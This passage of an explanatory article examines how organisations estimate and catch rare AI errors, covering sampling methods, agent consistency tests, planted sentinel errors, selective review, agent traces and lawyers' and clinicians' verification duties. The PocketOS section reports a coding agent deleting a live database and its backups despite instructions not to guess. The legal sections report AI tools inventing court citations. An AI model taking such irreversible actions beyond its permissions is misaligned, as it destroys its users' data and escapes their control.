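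The other approach records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the range that produces the rare output. It doesn't require finding an input that produces that output. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each recorded set of values into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works only if the two parts vary independently. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

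That ranking deserves some caution because, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, and recombining internal values gave estimates that were too high. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-100-million chance equals eight successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates were less biased but varied more, and a few were far too low. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

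Other researchers are adapting these ideas to complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling harmful answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then weighting them to estimate how often the original would give them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes pausing answers partway through and devoting more of the available computation to the unusual ones.

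*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", and researchers can't yet use its results to calculate an error rate for a product. Wu and Hilton's inputs were random strings of characters or words, unlike a doctor's questions. An estimate for one fixed prompt is closer to real use, but it doesn't measure how often users will write similar prompts.

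### Running the same task again

Most tests of agents run each task once, so their results don't show whether an agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks or fails a random tenth each time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will almost always succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 59% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score distinguishes the two kinds of agent by comparing five runs of each task.

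They also changed the conditions between runs. They had another model reword the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time, and altered details such as data formats. For each change, they divided the agent's accuracy afterward by its accuracy before. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when a request was merely reworded. An error rate measured with a tester's phrasing may therefore not hold for a customer who words the same request differently.

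Better models were not always more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

However, repeating the same tasks is a poor way to show that failures are rare. The 26 usable customer-service tasks, run five times each, give 130 runs. Even if all had been independent and successful, the failure probability p could still have been as high as 2.3%. But runs of the same task are not independent. If they always had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 26 trials, and p could have been as high as about 11%. A perfect consistency score doesn't show that failures are rare either, because an agent that makes the same mistake in all five runs also gets one.

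The results come from two tests, each run with one software setup, so agents built differently might behave differently. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also be less consistent with deliberate randomness left on.

### Testing people and AI together

Tests of the tool alone can at best estimate p, but harm also depends on how many errors people miss. Joint Activity Testing, a method developed at Ohio State University, measures how people perform with the tool when its advice is good, mediocre or poor. Dane Morey, one of its developers, argues in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* that because no algorithm is perfect, people and the AI together must be able to cope when the AI performs badly.

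Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, applied the method to nurses watching for patients about to need emergency care. They give the main numbers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes marking relevant data in the patient's vital signs, or with both.

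Performance meant how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A drop of 100% means participants were no more worried about emergencies than about other patients, and a larger drop means they were less worried about emergencies. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, while notes alone had similar but weaker effects.

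Misleading AI predictions led nurses to misjudge even cases that they handled easily without the AI. The researchers attribute this to a change in how nurses assessed the patients rather than to laziness, because participants did not reliably recognize when a prediction was wrong.

An average would have hidden the problem. Suppose nurses do 60% better with good predictions and 110% worse with misleading ones, and a fifth of predictions are misleading. On average, they do 26% better with the AI, and a hospital that looked only at that figure would buy it. But the right decision depends on how much harm a missed emergency does compared with the benefit of slightly better judgment on the other patients. Joint Activity Testing reports the good and bad cases separately so buyers can make that comparison.

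The method doesn't measure how often the bad cases occur, so the buyer still needs an estimate of p. It also depends on participants behaving as they would at work, and nearly all of them were students. The researchers write that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes, but a dozen licensed nurses are too few to establish that for this task. Ten cases are also too few for participants to get used to a tool that is almost always right. Measuring that effect would mean testing nurses after long use, and the researchers already describe their method as slow and expensive compared with automated tests.

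## Ways to design checks for rare errors

An organization that relies on people to catch a tool's rare errors can try to raise the catch probability q, lower the checking cost c, choose more carefully which outputs people check, or reduce the loss L from an error that gets through. Many remedies change more than one of these, and some improve one but worsen another.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which a firm randomly picks a share ρ of tasks as sentinel items and makes the AI answer them incorrectly. The firm already knows the right answers and pays reviewers a bonus b for each sentinel they correct. As long as reviewers can't tell which items are sentinels, they have to check everything to earn the bonuses.

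Theorem 4.1 in their paper says that a reviewer who weighs pay against effort will choose the level of effort e at which

ρ × u(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here u(b) is how much the reviewer values the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is the added burden of that effort. The tool's error probability p does not appear, so the reviewer's effort depends on the rate of planted errors and the bonus, however good the tool becomes.

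In the earlier example, a check costs $90 and catches 90% of errors. If 5% of the items are sentinels, a bonus of just over $2,000 per corrected sentinel is enough to make checking worthwhile for the worker, and the bonuses average about $90 per output. A bonus for correct outputs had to exceed $100,000 per output when the error rate was 0.1%. But sentinels only motivate people to check, without making the check worth its cost to the firm. When the error rate is 0.1% and an uncaught error costs $10,000, a $90 check prevents only $9 of harm on average. The firm should pay for it only if an error costs more than $100,000.

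A check for rare errors needs test items on which the AI's output is wrong (sentinels). Ordinary items with known answers aren't enough, because a reviewer who accepts everything will get them right whenever the AI does. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering correct outputs or reusing old AI errors that people have since corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers but may not resemble the AI's natural mistakes. Old errors are realistic, but there are few of them if the tool rarely fails. If a reviewer misses a sentinel, someone has to remove it before it reaches a patient or client.

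The theorem assumes that reviewers know the bonus and the rate of planted errors and respond rationally. Yin and colleagues tested a version of the scheme on survey and protein data and found that it cut the cost of reaching a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%. But they simulated the reviewers, using the same assumptions about how people respond to pay, so the experiments don't show that real reviewers would behave this way.

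### Threat images and probe trials

Airports already use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, who must take remedial training if their monthly score falls too low. The researchers wanted to know whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

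In the first experiment, 102 students searched displays of 12 shapes for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T. One block also included 50 extra trials with feedback. Some students saw these scattered among the ordinary trials, always with a T, while others saw them in a single run, with a T in half of them. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without a noticeable rise in false alarms. Students also searched slightly longer before deciding that a display had no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

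Later experiments showed that the benefit was narrow. When people searched for two letters, T and O, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes to items that looked like them. People did not inspect more items or need less evidence to report a target. The benefit seemed to come from targets appearing more common rather than from the feedback.

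If reviewers of AI-written contracts respond similarly, planting wrong dates will help them find wrong dates but may do little for missing clauses. The planted errors needn't be exact copies of real ones, since Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which planted guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives. But designers can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, so this method helps least with unexpected errors.

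Becker and colleagues report that most other attempts to make people search better have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. These included making people wait before answering, showing them which areas they had not looked at, and filming them while they searched. Software that disables the "approve" button for ten seconds may therefore not improve reviews. Asking people which item most resembled a target did remove the effect, but it required them to pick an item on every trial. The effect returned when other researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target.

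### A second reader

Planted items take up time that could go to a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared these two uses of time in the laboratory. One protocol imitated breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the other, only one person searched each real image at first and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then looked at whatever the searchers had marked.

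People reported targets more readily when some were planted. In an experiment with simulated tumors, they found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and they distinguished tumors from non-tumors about as well as with double reading. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 initial searchers, so a modest advantage for either protocol could have gone undetected. The planted targets also didn't keep the workload constant as intended. In the first experiment, which used letters, searchers took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear with planted targets, compared with 13.5 under double reading.

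Chen and Howe applied a stricter test, because they wanted a protocol that improved sensitivity and not just readiness to report errors. But greater readiness can still be useful if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. For example, a company that reviews commands that could delete its data might accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

The value of a second reader depends on whether the two readers miss the same errors. If each independently misses 30% of errors, both will miss only 9%. But in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited by Chen and Howe, people tended to miss the same targets. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed. The Victorian rule also decides by majority vote, so the third reader can overrule a correct objection. But that reader may miss less than the first two because someone has already pointed out where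 to look.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

People can review only the outputs the AI is unsure about. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with true-or-false statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and people recruited online could look things up before deciding.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
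| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its estimate | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate did no better than the AI alone, largely because they trusted their own judgment too much. In the first stage of the study, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. If a person must make every decision, for legal or other reasons, showing the AI's estimate is still better than hiding it.

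Under the best policy, nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes, and these may not be rare. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, did the same task with web search, it would decide about 86% of the statements alone, and overall accuracy would be 86.7%. If people got two thirds of the remaining statements right, about 9 of every 100 statements would be wrong and unchecked. Some of these would be mistakes in the answer key. When the researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors, they found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

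In the experiment, the AI decided alone when it put the chance that a statement was true above 69% or below 33%. Those cutoffs maximize the number of correct answers, which treats all mistakes as equally bad, so they would be far too loose for severe errors. In the earlier example, where an uncaught error costs $10,000, people should check every output that has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the loss is $1 million, the cutoff is 0.01%, and showing that the AI's most confident outputs meet it would require checking about 30,000 of them and finding no errors.

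A firm can also send reviewers a random sample of the confident outputs. If a million such outputs contained 1,000 errors (0.1%), a 1% sample would include about ten of them. Most of the errors would still get through, but the firm would learn that they existed and roughly how common they were.

### Answering before the AI does

"Cognitive forcing" features are designed to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One version has people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This prevents the AI from influencing their first judgment, but it saves little work because they still have to do the whole task.

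It also leaves open what to do when the two answers differ. If a physician is wrong in 5% of cases and the AI in 0.1%, they will disagree in about 50 of 1,000 cases, and the AI will be wrong in only about one of those. The physician will soon learn that deferring to the AI is nearly always right. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the LLM erred much more often than that, yet when it was wrong, physicians still gave up about a third of their correct first answers.

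A hospital could send every disagreement to a third person instead. If each referral costs $90 and it takes 50 referrals to find one AI error, each error found would cost $4,500, on top of the cost of having a physician do every case. That could be worth paying to prevent a death but not a billing mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions could be if a program combined people's assessments with the AI's as well as possible. The result was 75.3% accuracy, barely above the 74.9% from selective review, so they conclude that asking people for their views first would add almost nothing. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people had already seen the AI's estimate when they made their assessments. People who answered first might have contributed more independent information.

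### Paying people to think for themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* tested two bonuses for independent work. Its 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and could accept the AI's label for each image or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen the label themselves. The third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had chosen the label themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

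Both bonuses reduced how often people accepted the AI's label without trying the task, from about half of the time with no bonus to 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. But many people who earned the flat bonus gamed it by clicking "solve" and then entering the answer the AI had already given. The rate of such copying was 45% with the flat bonus, compared with 17% with no bonus.

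Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group they could easily be due to chance. On images that people usually classify better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus. However, people with this bonus also worked more slowly, so they probably got slightly fewer images right in total.

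For rare errors, the targeted bonus has the same weakness as selective review, because it pays nothing for finding a mistake that the AI made with high confidence. Sentinel items can cover such mistakes if some of the planted errors have high confidence ratings.

### Showing an agent's work

An agent that carries out a long task usually leaves a trace, a record of its steps that users can inspect. Better traces could make checking easier, more effective or both. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

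The first study found that the existing trace was long and tiring to read, and that people missed small but important errors. For example, when the agent compared the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The second study tried three kinds of summary. People recognized 39% of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements with the evidence for each. The tasks weren't evenly spread across the designs, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

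The researchers therefore built an interface around the requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. In the third study, people who correctly spotted a wrong result took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, and that accuracy rose only because nobody rejected a correct result with the new one.

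The new interface lowered c but left q at about 54%. It also raised the confidence ratings of people who accepted a wrong result, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The study is small, but the interface's design suggests a reason. Its check marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the user saw a green check mark next to it. A summary that relies on the agent's account will tend to repeat the agent's mistakes. An independent test of the result, such as looking in the shopping cart instead of reading the log, avoids this.

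### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the public account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the live data along with the recent backups, which were on the same volume.

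The newest surviving backup was three months old, so Crane and his customers had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental businesses could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars.

Written instructions not to guess did not stop the agent. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls. Railway's system also carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it.

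A routine approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An LLM's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, but if this one is right, a prompt written by the agent would have described a harmless cleanup. A developer who approves hundreds of harmless actions a day would probably have approved it. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions, as Magentic-UI does, would reduce the number of prompts, but the software that triggers them has to identify which actions are irreversible. At PocketOS, the cloud provider was in a better position than the agent to warn that the volume held live data and its backups.

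### Limiting the loss

Several ordinary precautions would have limited the damage at PocketOS even if nobody had noticed the mistake. The agent used an access token meant for a limited purpose, but the token gave it broad permissions, according to Techzine. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, the attempt to delete live data would have produced an error message, the kind of obvious failure Bainbridge recommended. If the provider had kept deleted volumes for a week, the company could have restored the data. Nightly backups in a separate location would have limited the loss to a day's bookings instead of three months'.

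These measures reduce L without depending on anyone's attention, but they can make people less careful. If p is 2% and better backups cut the loss per uncaught error from $10,000 to $2,000, the same $90 check prevents only $36 of expected harm, so a user who bears the whole loss will stop checking. Expected harm per output then rises from $20 to $40, although the total cost, including checking, falls from $110 to $40. Some losses also can't be reversed. For example, a backup can't retrieve confidential files that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

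Developers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. If an update causes a severe error once in 10,000 uses of a tool that people use a million times a day, releasing it to everyone at once causes 100 errors a day. If 1% of users get it first, it causes one a day. When users report only one error in five, about five errors will occur on average before the first report, whichever way the developer releases the update. But if the developer then needs two days to confirm the problem and withdraw the update, a full release causes 200 more errors in that time, while a release to 1% of users causes two.

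When a developer releases an update in stages, the first stage has to last long enough for someone to notice and report a problem. If the update causes one error a day and one in five errors is reported, a three-day first stage would end without any report more than half of the time, and the developer would then send the faulty update to everyone.

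## What lawyers, clinicians and auditors require of their members

Most professions tell members to verify whatever an AI tool gives them and punish those who don't, but have not redesigned their checks. A penalty raises the share of the loss L that falls on the user, so checking should stay worthwhile down to a lower error probability p. But a penalty doesn't reduce the effort of checking or make a tired reader more observant. Law is the best place to test this approach, because court filings are mostly public and opponents have a reason to look for mistakes in them.

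### From Mata to Ayinde

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The penalty was $5,000, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The judge found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had made false and misleading statements to the court.

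The High Court gave England's fullest account of the duty in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court's powers range from public criticism and costs orders to referral to the police, and the judges wrote that criticism alone would rarely be enough.

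The two cases show how several people can each assume that another has checked. In the first, a pupil barrister (a trainee in the final stage of qualifying) cited five cases that did not exist. The charity that had hired her did not normally check barristers' citations, and when the other side's solicitor complained, it took the fakes for minor errors in the references. In the second, a man claiming £89.4 million had done his own research, partly with AI. His solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it, and a barrister who saw the papers did not point out the fakes. According to a judicial assistant's list, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist.

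The High Court imposed no new penalty in the first case beyond referral to the regulators, but a judge had already ordered the barrister and the charity to pay £2,000 each. The court noted that there was already plenty of guidance on AI's weaknesses, such as the Bar Council's January 2024 advice to barristers not to take AI output on trust. The judges therefore extended responsibility to managing partners and heads of chambers, telling them to take practical measures and warning that courts would ask whether they had done so.

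A duty that begins when a lawyer uses AI is also weak because lawyers don't always know they are using it. The pupil barrister denied using AI tools but said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realizing what they were. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent, which the newspaper understood to have come from an AI answer to an internet search. A rule that covers every citation, whatever its origin, avoids this problem.

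### How much checking is enough?

The American Bar Association, whose ethics opinions guide US lawyers without binding them, advises in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers should not rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". How much is appropriate depends on the tool and the task, as LawNext (2024) reported. The opinion allows less checking of a tool made for legal work, particularly when the lawyer has had good experience with it.

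A commentary in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance", because companies keep changing their tools and last week's experience may not apply today. Arithmetic also supports the objection. A lawyer who checks 100 citations from a tool and finds them all genuine can conclude only that it invents fewer than about 3% of its citations. At a 3% rate, a brief with 20 citations has a 46% chance of containing at least one invented case.

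Lawyers can also be wrong about what a tool does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed her AI platform was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a standard legal database, and checked its own citations. It did not check them, and nonexistent cases appeared in eight court filings. Under the ABA's approach, her mistaken belief could have seemed to justify checking less.

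Some courts have tried making lawyers certify that they have checked any AI-generated text. Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered such a rule for all filings but rejected it, and that the Ninth Circuit has imposed a two-year certification requirement on one sanctioned firm. Newer rules tend to regulate citations rather than AI tools. One US state now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that the State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers.

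Signing a certification takes a second, so an overworked lawyer can do it without checking. The certification may be most useful afterward, because someone who has signed it can hardly claim not to have known that a check was necessary.

### Who finds the fakes, and what follows

Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to check a brief for fake citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's lawyer called them formatting errors and then filed more, bringing the total to 23. Some judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. According to a June 2026 ABA Journal article quoted by Currier, courts have admonished lawyers for failing to notice an opponent's fake citations, and in at least two cases have refused them legal fees or other relief.

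Judges, who are the last to review a document, can also miss AI errors. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge whose order contained a nonexistent appeal decision and statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge said the draft should never have been issued, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

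Sanctions against lawyers vary widely. In an Alabama case described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in the opponent's fees, and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice. Many other lawyers receive only a warning. The most complete record is a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in the database. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

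A rough calculation suggests that fines alone give lawyers little incentive to check citations by hand. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, the tool invents 1% of its citations, and someone notices half of the briefs that contain a fake. If 27% of those discoveries lead to a payment, and the payment is the US median of $3,000, the expected fine for not checking is about $74. Looking up 20 citations at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, which costs most firms more than that. The median understates the average fine, because a few payments are very large, and a lawyer also risks suspension and bad publicity.

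Candor also affects the sanction. In one case, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. The prospect of leniency gives lawyers a reason to admit errors quickly, which limits the damage but does not prevent the errors.

### Are these errors rare?

The figure that lawyers cite most often comes from *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025), which tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. The tools look up documents before answering, but they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, which is too often to count as rare failure.

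LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that those tests date from 2024, before the publishers released their current products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 210 research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools. The tools answered about 80% correctly, and lawyers working without AI answered 71%, according to LawNext (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest companies, did not take part. An answer can be wrong without containing anything invented, so the remaining 20% isn't comparable with the earlier hallucination rates. The results still show that a lawyer who used these tools daily would see many mistakes, though fewer than in a colleague's unaided work.

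*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers looked up every citation that successive ChatGPT models produced in legal documents. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with an early version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with the later GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so each document had more citations to check.

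If errors fall independently, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing an invented case at the lowest of those rates and a 74% chance at the rate for GPT-5.1. An error that is fairly rare per citation is therefore common per brief, and courts see the whole brief. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarizes an analysis, reported by Nature in 2026, which found that the newest models almost never invent academic sources. That analysis was a blog post without peer review, and legal citations may be harder, but the rate for current models could well be lower.

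In the cases known so far, lawyers who missed invented citations usually had not checked them. Bainbridge described a different problem, in which people grow numb after thousands of careful checks. If newer models really do invent only one citation in several thousand, lawyers will have even less reason to check, and boredom will start to cause those who do check to miss some too.

### Have the errors fallen?

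The number of recorded cases climbed steeply in the three years after *Mata*. Langham (2026) gives Charlotin's US figures as 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025. By October 2026 his list had 100 entries, including suspected and disputed cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

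Cases kept increasing after *Mata* and *Ayinde*, but many more people were using AI by then, and most of those responsible were not lawyers. Lee classes 64% of his entries as people or companies representing themselves and 18% as lawyers or their firms. Lawyers' professional duties don't bind litigants who represent themselves. However, cases involving US lawyers also rose, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, by Vaquill's count.

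The trend may now have reversed. Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his quarterly totals for the year.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recorded cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to late November | 117 |

At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. Part of the drop is probably due to delay, because Charlotin adds cases as he learns of them. His total rose by 150 between October 10 and late November. At most 117 of those cases can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 must date from earlier quarters. The counts for recent quarters will probably keep rising.

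Robert writes that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. If he is right, the duty to verify contributed little to it. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be one way to test this. Both groups benefit from better tools, but only lawyers face professional discipline, so a faster decline among lawyers would suggest that discipline works. The quarterly totals combine the two groups, so they don't allow this comparison.

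The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The types of error may also be changing. Keckley (2026) writes in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the scholar behind new research into the decline now sees risks in court that go beyond invented material. A fall in the errors that are easiest to find would be little evidence about how common the others are.

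### Clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024), an early warning about transcription errors, found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Over a third of these inventions had harmful content, such as made-up violence. The recordings were interviews with people who had a language disorder and with a comparison group, not medical consultations, and "harmful" refers to the words, not to an injury to anyone.

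AI scribes add a second step, in which an LLM turns the transcript into a note. In 2025 Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from such notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the relevant content. As with legal citations, a low error rate per item can mean a much higher rate per document. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing something invented. These figures don't describe any product on sale in 2026, because they combine several experimental versions of the software, and the researchers considerably reduced the serious errors by changing its instructions.

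Clinicians have a duty similar to that of lawyers. In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England expects them to review each note and correct it before anyone acts on it. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, already required them to keep clear and accurate records, and using a scribe doesn't change that.

Breaches are much less likely to come to light in medicine than in law. No opponent searches a medical note for mistakes, and no public database records what the patient said. If the clinic doesn't keep the recording, the doctor can check the note only against memory, which fades over a day of appointments. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing. An error may surface only when a patient reads the record or another clinician acts on it. The lack of well-known disciplinary cases is therefore weak evidence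 that doctors check their notes well.

Doctors checking an AI scribe's note have one advantage over lawyers checking a brief, because they were present at the consultation it records. A check made straight afterwards is quick and fairly well informed. By evening, the doctor may remember too little to do much more than proofread.

### Auditors, consultants and banks

Consulting firms have also published invented references. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a report on the welfare system that cited nonexistent academic sources and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic who read the published report pointed out the errors. In June 2026 a KPMG report on AI turned out to be full of AI hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026). Consultants are not a licensed profession, so sanctions come mostly from the client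 and the press. These sanctions are possible only if the report is public, and most consulting reports are not.

In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which inspects the work of the auditors who certify companies' accounts, published guidance on how audit firms can document their use of AI. The partner in charge of an audit stays responsible for its quality, whichever tools the team used. The regulator also reviewed the six largest firms and found that they did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality, so they couldn't say whether errors had fallen.

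Banks have begun to worry about the people who review AI output. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals on which human factor most threatened their AI safety. The most common answer, from 34%, was reviewers' tendency to defer to the AI. Ryan Hildebrand, Bankwell Bank's chief innovation officer, said the output has become so good that he "can see where verification doesn't happen like it should". These are opinions, and the survey did not measure how many errors reviewers miss.

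The consultant Leigh Coney recommends that firms plant errors, rotate reviews between teams, appoint a weekly "AI skeptic" and bring in outside reviewers. Coney also suggests having reviewers rate their confidence before and after each check, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. American Banker reports no results from banks that have tried any of these measures. Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that planted errors will help reviewers, but mainly in catching similar errors. Rotation requires few resources, but new reviewers will presumably also get bored after seeing a thousand correct loan files.

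### The trouble with checking everything

The most common objection to an individual duty is that it cancels the benefit of the tool. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them. That can be slower than doing the work by hand. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) adds that workers who are asked to do more will cut corners somewhere. Lawyers already give lack of time as a reason for not checking citations, according to *Who Checks the Citations?*

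A related complaint is that the duty mostly determines whom to blame. If an employer sets a quota of 50 reviews a day and also requires each one to be thorough, the quota makes thoroughness impossible, but the rule still makes any missed error the reviewer's fault. The pupil barrister in *Ayinde* said nobody supervised her work in the second half of her training, which her chambers disputed. The High Court took her claim seriously enough to ask the regulator to look at her supervisors as well.

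Both objections are strongest when a check means redoing the work. In law, part of the time spent checking isn't extra, because lawyers had to read the cases they cited before AI existed. And some checks now take almost no time. The nonprofit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers a service that compares all the citations in a document with more than 18 million known ones and flags those it can't find. It also has a simpler web page that looks up one citation at a time.

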